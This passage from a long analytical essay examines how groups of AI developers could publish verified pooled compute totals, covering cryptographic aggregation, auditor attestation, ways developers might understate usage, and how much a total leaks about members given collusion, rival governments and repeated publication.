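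An accountant would be a trusted intermediary, as METR and Cal OES are. It could ask A why its compute had halved since last quarter, or notice that E had reported in the wrong units. But it would also hold everyone's secrets in one place, and a court might order it to hand over its files. With three servers, a thief would have to break into all three, and a court would have to reach three organizations, possibly in three countries.

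If five developers can agree on an accountant, they should probably hire that accountant, because mistakes are much easier to fix when somebody can see the figures. This wasn't an option in Boston, because nobody wanted the job.

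## How does the verifier know the figures going in are true and complete?

Secure aggregation hides a false figure just as well as a true one, so A can enter 10 units instead of 40 and lower the group's total to 70. Better cryptography inside the computation can't fix this. As *Lightweight and Secure Two-Party Range Queries over Outsourced Encrypted Databases* (2014) notes, no secure protocol can stop a participant from changing its own input.

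Lying can even leave a developer as the only one who knows the true total. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* gives an example in which a participant lies to a trusted party about its secret, then corrects for the lie to get the true answer, which no one else learns. In the same way, A knows that it left out 30 units, so it can add them to the group total of 70 and get the true total of 100, while the verifier and the other four developers believe that the industry has slowed down.

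A pooled claim needs attested inputs, which are figures that an auditor or a measuring device has confirmed before they enter the computation.

### An auditor's signature

In the simplest method, an auditor checks A's records and digitally signs the statement that A used 40 units. Each developer can have a different auditor, so nobody has to see all five figures. An American firm could audit A and a Chinese firm could audit D, which is easier to arrange than finding one auditor everybody trusts. But the verifier then has to trust five auditors, and each developer will probably pay its own.

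Cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). An auditor could compare a developer's own logs with its cloud bills, or with its electricity bills where it owns the data center. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) list audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply among the methods the US could introduce in about a year. They rate such audits as moderately effective for export controls.

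Auditors may also need to visit the machines, but inspectors can be deceived. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial numbers, in place of machines that had already left the country. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A developer could use the same trick to hide the move of chips from a declared data center to a hidden one, so inspectors should at least check that the machines work.

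OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the companies that have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Monitoring model safety doesn't necessarily include counting chips. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The same article illustrates how hard it is to keep auditors independent, since OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of AI tokens that METR used to investigate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

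An auditor could sign a compute figure today, but the verifier would have to judge for itself whether the auditor was competent and independent.

### Sealing the figure

The signature has to apply to the number A actually enters, but A enters that number in hidden form. Two cryptographic tools solve this problem. A commitment is a short code that A computes from its figure and a random number. It hides the figure but prevents A from later claiming that it used a different one. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about the data.

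Developer A first shows the auditor its records and the figure inside its commitment. If the two agree, the auditor signs the commitment, so the figure doesn't appear on the signed document. A then sends its masked figure to the server with a zero-knowledge proof that the number under the mask is the one in the signed commitment. If A tries to enter a different figure, such as 10, it can't produce the proof.

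Cryptographers have built most of the parts. *Armadillo* (2025) describes an earlier protocol in which each participant commits to its figure and its mask, then proves that it added them correctly. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) explains that servers in systems based on Prio can confirm that a contribution is valid without learning anything else about it. But "valid" usually means that the entry has the right form or lies in a permitted range. A's false 10 would pass, so the auditor's signature is needed to connect the number to A's records.

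Commitments can also protect the total. In Pedersen commitments, a common type, everybody uses the same two public numbers, g and h. A developer with figure x picks a random number r and publishes gˣ × hʳ, using arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number. Multiplying powers of the same number adds the exponents, so the product of all five commitments is g¹⁰⁰ × hᴿ, where 100 is the total of the five figures and R is the sum of the five random numbers. The developers use secure aggregation twice, once for the figures and once for the random numbers, and publish 100 and R. Anyone can then check whether the product of the five signed commitments equals g¹⁰⁰ × hᴿ.

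The numbers won't match if a dishonest server announces 80 instead of 100, or if A enters 10. In the second case, this check alone can't show whose entry was wrong, but a separate proof from each developer would.

### Random spot checks

An auditor can't read every record of a company that runs thousands of jobs a day, but can check a random sample. The developer can commit to each record when creating it, before the auditor chooses which ones to see. A then can't fix false records after learning which ones the auditor wants. Suppose 1 percent of A's records are false and the auditor recognizes a false record on sight. The chance that 300 random records are all genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the auditor will catch A about 95 percent of the time.

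Sampling can check only records that exist. If A never logs the jobs that used 30 of its 40 units, its remaining records will all be true, and the auditor will find no errors however many it samples. The auditor should also pick chips and hours at random and ask what each chip was doing then. With three-quarters of the work missing from the log, the auditor would probably find a gap on the first or second try. This check requires a full list of A's chips, which A may not want to provide.

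A developer might eventually be able to prove facts about its training without an auditor reading any of the records. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the developer commit to its data, starting model and training procedure before it begins, and then to intermediate results at every step. An auditor can pick a step and demand a zero-knowledge proof that the declared procedure produced those results. Devices on the network between the machines keep their own fingerprints of the traffic, so the developer can't invent a training run.

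In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away and would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. An earlier estimate for zero-knowledge proofs of training put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. But Peigné-Lefebvre's design covers only the simplest kind of large training run. It leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the model for each word), both of which the team acknowledges are increasingly important at the frontier. They write that enforcement of training rules currently relies on what developers report about themselves.

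### Meters and chips

A verifier could check a figure with a measuring device instead of relying on a person's word. Power is an obvious choice because every calculation uses energy, and an inspector can put a meter on the power cable without touching the developer's chips. But the energy a calculation uses depends on the data, the chip's voltage and how precisely the chip stores its numbers, all of which the developer controls.

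Suppose a developer declares 100 operations, and honest operations of that kind use between 1 and 1.5 joules each. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 150 joules. A cheating developer could do the declared work with as little energy as possible, 100 joules, and have 50 left. If its hidden operations use half a joule each, it can hide another 100, as long as the machine has time to run them. In general, the energy available for hidden work is the number of declared operations multiplied by the uncertainty in the energy each one uses, plus some slack from things like cooling. Dividing that by the energy each hidden operation uses gives the number of operations the developer can hide.

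Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured power use on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared number format. (The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work can use a faster format.) A real cheat might not be able to reach this upper limit, but they also found a schedule that hides at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity. With all the extra checks they considered, such as rerunning the declared work at a known chip setting, the limit falls to 0.059. So a power meter by itself is a poor way to confirm that A used 40 units, though it could be a useful check on an auditor's work.

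Meters are better for identifying what sort of work a machine is doing. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator claimed to be only answering users' requests and did not try to hide the training. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 percent of those runs. In small tests, an operator using the disguise also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

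A sensor closer to the chip can do better if it learns from recordings that contain only declared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that learned what declared work looks like from recordings of a chip's electric current. It then detected all 188 episodes in which the operator alternated declared work with forbidden training, typically within about three seconds. But if the operator secretly ran training while making the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training later.

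Ideally, each chip would count its own operations and sign the result. Chips from Nvidia and others already have some of the necessary security features, including one that lets a chip run only approved system software. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that hackers could defeat the current versions of these features. Kimpson and colleagues say the tamper-resistant monitoring software that a chip would need doesn't exist yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches a special processor, housed in a secure enclosure, that could, for example, count operations across many chips.

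None of this technology is ready for a treaty, as David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*. Developers that wanted to publish a pooled total next quarter would have to rely on auditors, logs and bills instead.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

The most detailed recent plan for using auditors in this way comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that favors slowing AI development. In November 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research, serving customers and other uses, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described how a company could do this.

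The company first logs every job with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the person responsible and, depending on the job, the model and data. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI systems and people then classify each job by whether it helps make AI more capable. In one made-up example, 64 percent of the compute goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers.

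The company publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates, its estimated error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities. The auditor verifies the disclosure, and the company also has to publish any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Dean and Larsen want the numbers to appear where false statements carry penalties, such as in a company's financial disclosures.

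They consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. They are especially worried that a company might use outside compute that doesn't appear in its logs, or label capabilities research as something else. They estimate that more robust auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under significant pressure. Nobody has tried the system at an AI company yet, and Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote in the group's blog post announcing the plan that they weren't very confident in any particular detail. The 6 percent is therefore best treated as a target.

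### If only the total came out

These disclosures are named claims, since each company publishes its own breakdown. A group could keep most of the system but publish only a total. Each company would still log and classify its jobs, and the auditor would still check them. The auditor would then sign a commitment to the result, and the company would enter that result into the secure aggregation. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification, so the proposal doesn't depend on naming companies.

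The companies would have to report amounts instead of percentages, because averaging percentages from companies of different sizes gives the wrong group percentage. Suppose A uses 60 percent of its 40 units for capabilities research and E uses 20 percent of its 5 units. Together they use 25 of 45 units, or about 56 percent, whereas the average of the two percentages is 40. The companies would also have to agree on definitions and chip conversion rates beforehand, because nobody can adjust a total for differences in how companies count, as a reader of named disclosures could.

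More importantly, pooling means fewer people could spot a lie. If developer A publishes a figure of 10 units under its own name, hundreds of its engineers may know that this is false, and one of them might tell somebody. If the only public number is a total of 70, those engineers don't know what A entered, and rivals and journalists can't compare A's figure with its data centers. A pooled claim therefore needs stricter audits than a named one, because the auditors have to catch errors that the public might otherwise have helped to find.

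There is also no single developer to punish for a false total. Each developer should therefore sign its own entry as well, so that it remains legally responsible for that figure even though the public never sees it.

### Compute that nobody counted

Even if all the figures are true, some may be missing. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. A developer that wants to cheat needs to defeat only the weaker check. An auditor can confirm every job in A's declared data centers and still miss 30 units in a building that A didn't mention.

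Satellite images and power-grid monitoring can reveal frontier-scale data centers, but a developer could spread its chips over many small sites, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). His simulations suggest that about $31 million of hardware, in clusters too small to need registration under any current proposal, could carry out 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for extra duties. Reaching California's threshold, which is ten times higher, would cost $3.8 billion, because coordinating thousands of small sites wastes a lot of compute. Hiding a modest amount of compute is therefore cheap, but hiding a leading developer's whole operation would be very expensive.

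A developer might also split a large job into smaller ones to stay below a legal limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect this. A total is less vulnerable to splitting, because the pieces still add up to the same amount as long as somebody declares each one.

Honest developers could also get the total wrong by counting the same compute twice. Suppose A uses 40 units, 15 of them rented from B, and B uses 25 units of its own. C, D and E account for the other 35.

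| Who counts the rented 15 units | A reports | B reports | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, the user | 40 | 25 | 100 |
| Only B, the owner | 25 | 40 | 100 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 115 |
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 85 |

Counting by user and counting by owner both give the right total, but counting by owner puts A under the 30-unit limit and B over it. If the limit exists to slow the training of new models, the user should count the compute, because the user decides what to train.

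Anthropic, for example, buys computing power from Google, which develops competing models, and from Amazon and Microsoft. More than 40 percent of its revenue comes through the three companies' cloud marketplaces, according to Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Google's cloud, either company could plausibly claim the compute or leave it to the other. In early November, Anthropic had not disclosed how much it paid each company or filed the computing contracts with its application to go public, so outsiders couldn't have sorted this out. The auditors could do so by requiring both companies to commit to the amount rented and to prove in zero knowledge that the two commitments contain the same number.

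### Developers who stay out

Suppose the verifier estimates from chip sales that the five developers used 100 units of compute. If E, which used 5 units, refuses to take part or enters zero, the total will be 95. The verifier can't tell from this number whether E's compute is missing or everyone has counted a little too low, because a 6 percent error on a total of 100 is 6 units, which is more than E used.

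Unintentional errors would partly cancel. If each developer's count were off by 6 percent in a random direction, the total would typically be off by about 3 units, and the loss of E would be easier to see. But developers who want to look slow will all understate their counts, and the total can then be the full 6 units too low.

Publishing the list of participants would show that E had stayed out, without revealing anyone's figure. But if E had joined and entered zero, the list would not show the zero, and it would not reveal a sixth developer that nobody had heard of. With named claims, the verifier could at least see that E had entered zero.

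Leaving E's 5 units out of the total may not matter much for an industry-wide limit, but leaving out a whole country would. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). If every American developer took part and every Chinese one stayed out, the total would miss about a tenth of the two countries' compute, even if all the American figures were exact.

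### Is a total too coarse for rival states?

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, expects that checking only high-level figures, such as the total compute used to train a model, won't be enough to stop covert AI development. He assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. The United States and China would then have little reason to trust a signature from each other's auditors. He therefore wants evidence of every individual job. A total for five developers is even coarser than the figures he criticizes.

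The verifier can test detailed evidence and still publish only a total. In Cankaya's design, devices on the network record fingerprints of the data going in and out of the servers, while the data itself stays in the building. The verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers, some trusted by each side. These computers rerun the work and must agree before they release a result, in a format both sides accepted in advance. For a pooled claim, that result could be a signed commitment to the developer's compute, ready for secure aggregation.

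This answers the objection for limits on compute. It doesn't help with other rules on his list, such as a ban on using models that haven't passed agreed tests, because a developer can break that ban without using more compute. The design is also a working draft that depends on guarded data centers and on equipment that nobody has yet tested against a hostile government. Until somebody builds it, an American verifier will have little reason to believe a total that rests on Chinese auditors' signatures, and the same goes for a Chinese verifier relying on American auditors.

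## What does a total give away when only a few developers take part?

Suppose all five developers enter their true figures, the auditors confirm them and nobody breaks the cryptography. The group publishes its total of 100 units. Developer B subtracts its own 25 and learns that the other four used 75. Better cryptography can't stop this, since B used only its own figure and the published total.

Cryptographers' guarantees deliberately don't cover what the result itself reveals. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) calls whatever an attacker can infer from the public result "acceptable leakage". Having a trusted third party, such as an accountant, or a sealed chip add up the figures wouldn't prevent this leakage. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, add that the standard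 definition of security doesn't limit what the participants may compute. Designers usually assume that the participants have picked a calculation that doesn't reveal too much, but have few ways to check.

### Subtraction, guesswork and collusion

B's subtraction doesn't reveal much by itself, since A could have used anything from 0 to 75 units. B can learn more by estimating what the others used. Suppose B estimates that C, D and E used 20, 10 and 5 units, and is sure that each estimate is off by no more than 20 percent. Together those three then used between 28 and 42 units, which leaves between 33 and 47 for A. Even 33 is over the agreed limit of 30, so B knows that A broke the agreement, although the group published only a total. B would still be certain even if its estimates could be off by as much as 28 percent.

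The same method works badly against a small developer. If A subtracts its own 40 units from the total and estimates B, C and D's use to within 20 percent, it can conclude only that E used between 0 and 16 units. A total therefore exposes the biggest members most, which is a problem because a limit on compute is mainly aimed at them and a total without them would be of very little use.

Developers who collude can calculate what others used instead of guessing. If A, C, D and E share their figures, they find that they used 75 of the 100 units, so B must have used exactly 25. If only C, D and E share theirs, they learn that A and B used 65 together, which is less useful but still more than any of them knew alone.

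How much a total gives away therefore depends on the effective group size, which counts developers that share their figures as one. When four of the five share their figures, the effective group size is two. The four can then subtract their combined figure from the total to get the fifth developer's figure, and the fifth can subtract its own to get the four's combined figure.

One developer can know another's figures without any collusion. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research organization estimates each developer's compute. Google owns Google DeepMind and rents capacity to Anthropic, so it knows DeepMind's figure and a good part of Anthropic's. SpaceX, the parent of another developer, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Contracts presumably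 restrict how these companies may use what they know about their customers, but a cautious developer would not rely on those restrictions when counting how many independent members the pool has.

### How many other members are enough?

Baccarini and colleagues tried to measure how much being in a group protects its members. They had in mind the Boston wage surveys, whose designers had recommended at least five contributors without calculating how much a total for five would disclose.

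They divide the participants into attackers, targets and "spectators", meaning everyone else. The attackers can always subtract their own figures from the total, and entering a false figure wouldn't teach them anything extra. Only the spectators' figures hide the target's from the attackers.

The measure of what an attacker learns is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. If everyone's figures come independently from the same bell curve and there are n spectators, the attacker learns ½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits about a single target. The spread of its estimate also shrinks, to √(n/(n + 1)) of what it was before:

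| Spectators | What the attacker learns | How much narrower its estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact figure | 100% |
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 29% |
| 2 | 0.29 bits | 18% |
| 3 | 0.21 bits | 13% |
| 5 | 0.13 bits | 9% |
| 24 | 0.03 bits | 2% |

Baccarini and colleagues got similar results with several other distributions, including the one economists normally use for salaries. With realistic salary figures, the loss was below 5 percent of the attacker's original uncertainty when there were five spectators, and below 1 percent when there were 24. They conclude that a total discloses little even when only a few people take part.

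This seems to conflict with the example. When B investigates A, there are three spectators, so the total should narrow B's estimate of A by only 13 percent. Yet B placed A between 33 and 47.

B already knew a lot about the spectators, whereas the attacker in the model knows only that their figures come from the same distribution as the target's. That assumption may be fair for a hundred Boston employers, but the frontier AI companies study one another closely.

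Suppose the attacker's uncertainty about the target's figure is s, and its uncertainty about the spectators' combined figure is u. If both are bell-shaped and independent, learning the total reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the target to s × u / √(s² + u²). This is always less than u, so spectators protect the target only as far as the attacker is unsure of their figures. For example, if attacker B knows the combined figure for C, D and E to within about 7 units, it can work out target A's figure from the total to within about 7 units too, however little it knew about A before.

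A developer deciding whether to join a pool should therefore consider how well its rivals can estimate the other members' figures, as well as how many other members there are.

### How much people already know about AI compute

The answer seems to be quite a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that five leading developers had at the end of 2025. It expresses this in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power:

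| Developer | Median estimate (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

Most of these ranges are wider than the 20 percent margin in the example, and only SpaceXAI's is narrower. But an outside organization made these estimates mainly from public information, and a rival developer with contacts among chip suppliers and cloud companies might make better ones.

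Epoch's methods show that such figures are hard to keep secret. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers used about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, though Epoch warns that OpenAI may be biased. So at least one developer already estimates a competitor's capacity, much as B does in the example.

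Leaving out names did little to hide the companies either. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed to a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud services. Epoch AI concluded that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that two unnamed customers made up 45 and 20 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other customer exceeded 10 percent. Epoch identified the two as almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. It then used the 10 percent threshold to calculate that Meta was spending at most $800 million a year with CoreWeave, although the filing gave no figure for Meta.

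Suppose the five developers had published a verified total for the end of 2025, and it matched the sum of Epoch's medians, about 6.13 million. The next table gives a rough calculation of how closely different people could then estimate Google DeepMind's capacity, assuming the errors in Epoch's estimates are bell-shaped and independent.

| Who is estimating | Width of the 90% range for Google DeepMind |
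|---|---|
| An outsider without the total | 1.5 million |
| An outsider with the total | 1.1 million |
| OpenAI with the total | 1.0 million |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 0.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together | 0.15 million |
| All four other developers together | 0 |

The total would help an outsider, or OpenAI acting alone, only modestly. It would reveal much more if Meta joined the other two colluders, because SpaceXAI would then be the only other developer besides DeepMind outside their group, and everyone already has a good idea of how much SpaceXAI uses. The three could place DeepMind between about 1.50 and 1.65 million without SpaceXAI's help, so including SpaceXAI in the pool does little to hide DeepMind's figure from them.

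The true results could differ somewhat, since Epoch's errors aren't fully independent. For example, several of its estimates rely on the same chip sales figures. But the general pattern would hold, and it suggests that a single total for these five would be fairly safe as long as most of them kept their own figures private.

Pooling figures from the chips' owners instead of the developers wouldn't produce a larger group. The total would cover more compute, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the global figure at around 20 million H100 equivalents, more than three times what the five developers used. But five owners would dominate that total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google alone had about a quarter. All of them except Meta also rent large amounts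 of compute to developers whose figures the pool is supposed to protect.

### When a member leaves

Publishing a total every quarter can reveal more than publishing it once, because an attacker can compare quarters. If the total is 100 with developer E in the pool and 95 after E leaves, and the other four developers' usage hasn't changed, the attacker can tell that E used 5 units without estimating anything or colluding with anyone. The same subtraction works when a developer joins.

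Secure aggregation protects each quarter's figures separately, but it doesn't protect against comparisons between quarters. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) describes the same problem in systems that train a model on many users' devices. If the participating users change from round to round, the server can eventually work out each user's contribution, even though it sees only a sum each round.

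Fast growth gives AI developers some protection here. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, or grew about 40 percent a quarter. If A, B, C and D grew by only 10 percent in the quarter when E left, their combined total would rise from 95 to 104.5, and E's departure would be hard to see. To work out E's old figure, an attacker would have to predict the other four developers' growth. A prediction accurate to within 2 percentage points would give E's old figure to within about 2 units.

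That protection disappears if the group publishes two totals for the same quarter. It might do this when E leaves, because readers will want to know whether the remaining developers have grown, and the obvious way to show them is to recalculate last quarter's total without E. Anyone can then subtract the new total of 95 from the original 100 to get E's figure. The Boston surveys could publish a separate total for employers that took part twice, because dozens of employers come and go between surveys and subtraction would reveal only their combined figures. With five AI developers, usually only one will leave at a time, so the group has to choose between a fair comparison and that developer's privacy.

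Baccarini and colleagues also studied this problem, and recommend keeping about half the spectators and replacing the rest when a group repeats a calculation with unchanged figures. With ten spectators, the target then loses about 31 percent as much privacy in the second calculation as in the first. This advice is sensible for salary surveys, but there are too few frontier developers to replace half the spectators.

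E also can't fix the problem by refusing to take part again. Its figure is already in the first total, and a second total without E exposes that figure.

### The SCRAM pilot

The clearest practical warning about small groups comes from cybersecurity. Companies rarely disclose their losses from attacks, so researchers at MIT built a platform called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) to add up those losses in encrypted form. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes the first run, which involved six large firms, 171 security measures and 49 incidents.

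MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* says that SCRAM computed the results without unlocking the data, then had every firm use its own secret key to help unlock only the answer. The article gives slightly different numbers, seven firms and 50 incidents. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm had formatted its data wrongly, which might explain the difference.

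The SCRAM run identified three types of security failure that had each cost the group more than $1 million, including failures to stop malware. The firms had been unwilling to share this information before.

One result also revealed every firm's answer, as any count does when it includes everybody. All the firms said they had blocked access to unauthorized ports, which are network entry points that a company doesn't intend to use, although attacks through such ports had caused many of the expensive losses. This is the answer a security officer would want to give, so revealing it probably didn't embarrass anyone. If all the firms had admitted to leaving the ports open, attackers would have learned from the count that they could try any of them.

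SCRAM also publishes many totals at once. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, describes a later run with 25 firms that produced 161 numbers, including the total cost of all incidents, the cost associated with each of 22 security measures, and the number of incidents in each of five cost bands. An attacker can combine these numbers, even though each may look harmless by itself.

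Suppose the firms report three incidents with a total cost of $9 million. Two cost between $50,000 and $500,000 each, and one cost more than $5 million. The two smaller incidents together cost between $100,000 and $1 million, so the large one cost between $8 million and $8.9 million. If a newspaper has reported that a particular member suffered a serious attack that year, readers know roughly what the attack cost that firm.

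A computer can do the same thing with hundreds of totals, using linear programming. The attacker writes each published total as an equation and adds any other limits they know, such as the edges of the cost bands. The computer then finds the lowest and highest values for one firm's figure that are consistent with all of them. Publishing another total can narrow that range but never widen it.

*Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024), an MIT master's thesis, used linear programming to show that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Two of SCRAM's designers, Andrew Lo and Taylor Reynolds, helped supervise the thesis, so the finding didn't come from a competitor trying to discredit the system. An earlier MIT thesis, *Beyond Cryptography* (Pence, 2022), examined the privacy of SCRAM's counts when few firms contribute. Both theses proposed remedies, which face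 the usual problem that protecting a small group tends to make its results less accurate.

The finding only partly applies to AI. A single compute total should be much safer than the 161 numbers from SCRAM's later run, because it gives the attacker only one equation per quarter. But verifiers would probably want more than a single total. For example, if the developers pooled the breakdowns by use that the AI Futures Project proposes, they would publish a total for each category.

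Some categories might have very few contributors. Suppose only two of the group's five members, A and B, do a certain kind of training, using 12 and 8 units of compute. The effective group size for that category is two. The category total would be 20, and B could subtract its own 8 to learn exactly how much A used. This could be worse for A than revealing its overall compute, because rivals can learn more from a breakdown about what A is trying to do.

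### When the developers answer to rival governments

Governments can reduce the effective group size even if no developer wants them to. Suppose A, B and C answer to one government and D and E to another, and each government can see its own developers' figures. The pool of five companies then has an effective group size of two. If the total is 100 units and A, B and C used 85, the first government can subtract to learn that D and E together used 15. The second government can work out the combined figure for A, B and C in the same way.

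The developers keep some protection, because the second government learns only that A, B and C used 85 units between them, not that A used 40. It could still divide up the 85 using public estimates like Epoch's. The national totals have no protection, so the cryptography has achieved nothing if those were what the governments wanted to hide.

If the two governments don't mind revealing their national totals to each other, they could exchange them in confidence. That would tell them just as much and keep the 100 from everybody else. Each government could also ask questions about the other's figure, which is difficult when it sees only a sum. Secure aggregation would still be useful inside each country if the developers there didn't want their own government to see their individual figures, but that arrangement differs from the one in the example.

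The United States and China are the obvious pair. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. That is a much smaller step than exchanging compute figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute.

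If the American government subtracted the American companies' numbers from the joint total, it would be left with exactly what the Chinese companies had entered, even though their share is so small. Mistakes in the American numbers would not affect the result, because the total would contain the same mistakes.

China might have a particular reason to keep that number private. Epoch's estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the Chinese figure in the pool included both and was far above the public estimates, American officials would have a good idea of how much they had been missing. The Chinese companies would know this in advance, so China would have an incentive to stay out of the pool or enter a figure that was too low. American officials might therefore learn less from a joint total than the arithmetic suggests.

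A third bloc would help if it were large and independent. Suppose F, a developer that answers to a third government, joins with 20 units and raises the total to 120. The first government subtracts its 85 and learns that D, E and F used 35 together. If it can estimate F's use to within 20 percent, it can place D and E's combined use between 11 and 19 units, but it no longer knows the exact figure. With one spectator about as large and uncertain as the target, Baccarini and colleagues' formula implies that the total narrows the estimate of the target by 29 percent instead of making it exact.

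A small third bloc would be much less useful. If F used only 2 units, the first government would be left with 17. If it also knew that F couldn't have used more than 2, it would know that D and E had used at least 15. And if the third government shared F's figure with either of the other two, that government could subtract it and get the exact total for the other's developers. An American ally might therefore help hide American developers' total from China, but China would have little reason to think that the ally helped hide Chinese developers' total from the United States.

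The governments could instead publish only whether the total was below a limit. *Privacy-Preserving Power Flow Analysis via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2024) suggests something similar for electricity grids. In an example with three participants that both produce and use power, the computation would check whether the grid was operating within its limits, rather than release values that might give away a participant's data.

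If the limit in the AI example were 150 units, the answer would be that the group had stayed below it. The first government would learn that D and E had used less than 65 units, and the second that A, B and C had used less than 135. Probably neither would be surprised. But if the limit were 105, the first government would learn from the same answer that D and E had used less than 20, which is close to their actual use. The closer a limit is to the real total, the more the answer reveals, and repeated answers can reveal even more.

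A limit far above the total would protect both governments, but it would let the group grow from 100 units to 149 without anyone noticing. Two governments trying to slow AI development would presumably want to know about such growth, so they may find it easier to show each other their national totals.

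## What does a yes-or-no answer about the whole group give away?

Checking that the total stayed below 150 units doesn't show whether each developer stayed below 30. To find out without seeing any figures, a verifier can ask whether any developer used 30 or more. In the example the answer is yes, because A used 40. How much that answer reveals depends on whom people already suspected. A "no" would reveal that every developer stayed below 30.

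### The dining cryptographers

Chaum (1988), in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, imagined three cryptographers at a restaurant. The waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of the three or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to know whether the NSA is paying, without exposing a colleague if it isn't.

Each pair of cryptographers flips a coin that the third can't see. Each cryptographer then says aloud whether the two coins they can see match, but one who is paying says the opposite. Suppose nobody is paying and the coins come up heads, heads and tails. One cryptographer sees two heads and says "same", while the other two each see a head and a tail and say "different". Two people can see each coin, so the number of "differents" is always even when nobody is paying. An odd number means one of the three is paying, and the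 other two can't tell who it is because neither has seen all three coins.

The coins do the same job as the masks that cancel in pairs in secure aggregation. But if two people both claim to be paying, their lies also cancel, and the diners wrongly conclude that the NSA is paying. That error hardly matters for a restaurant bill, but two developers could easily cross a line in the same quarter, and the group's answer would then be a false "no".

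### Zeros and random numbers

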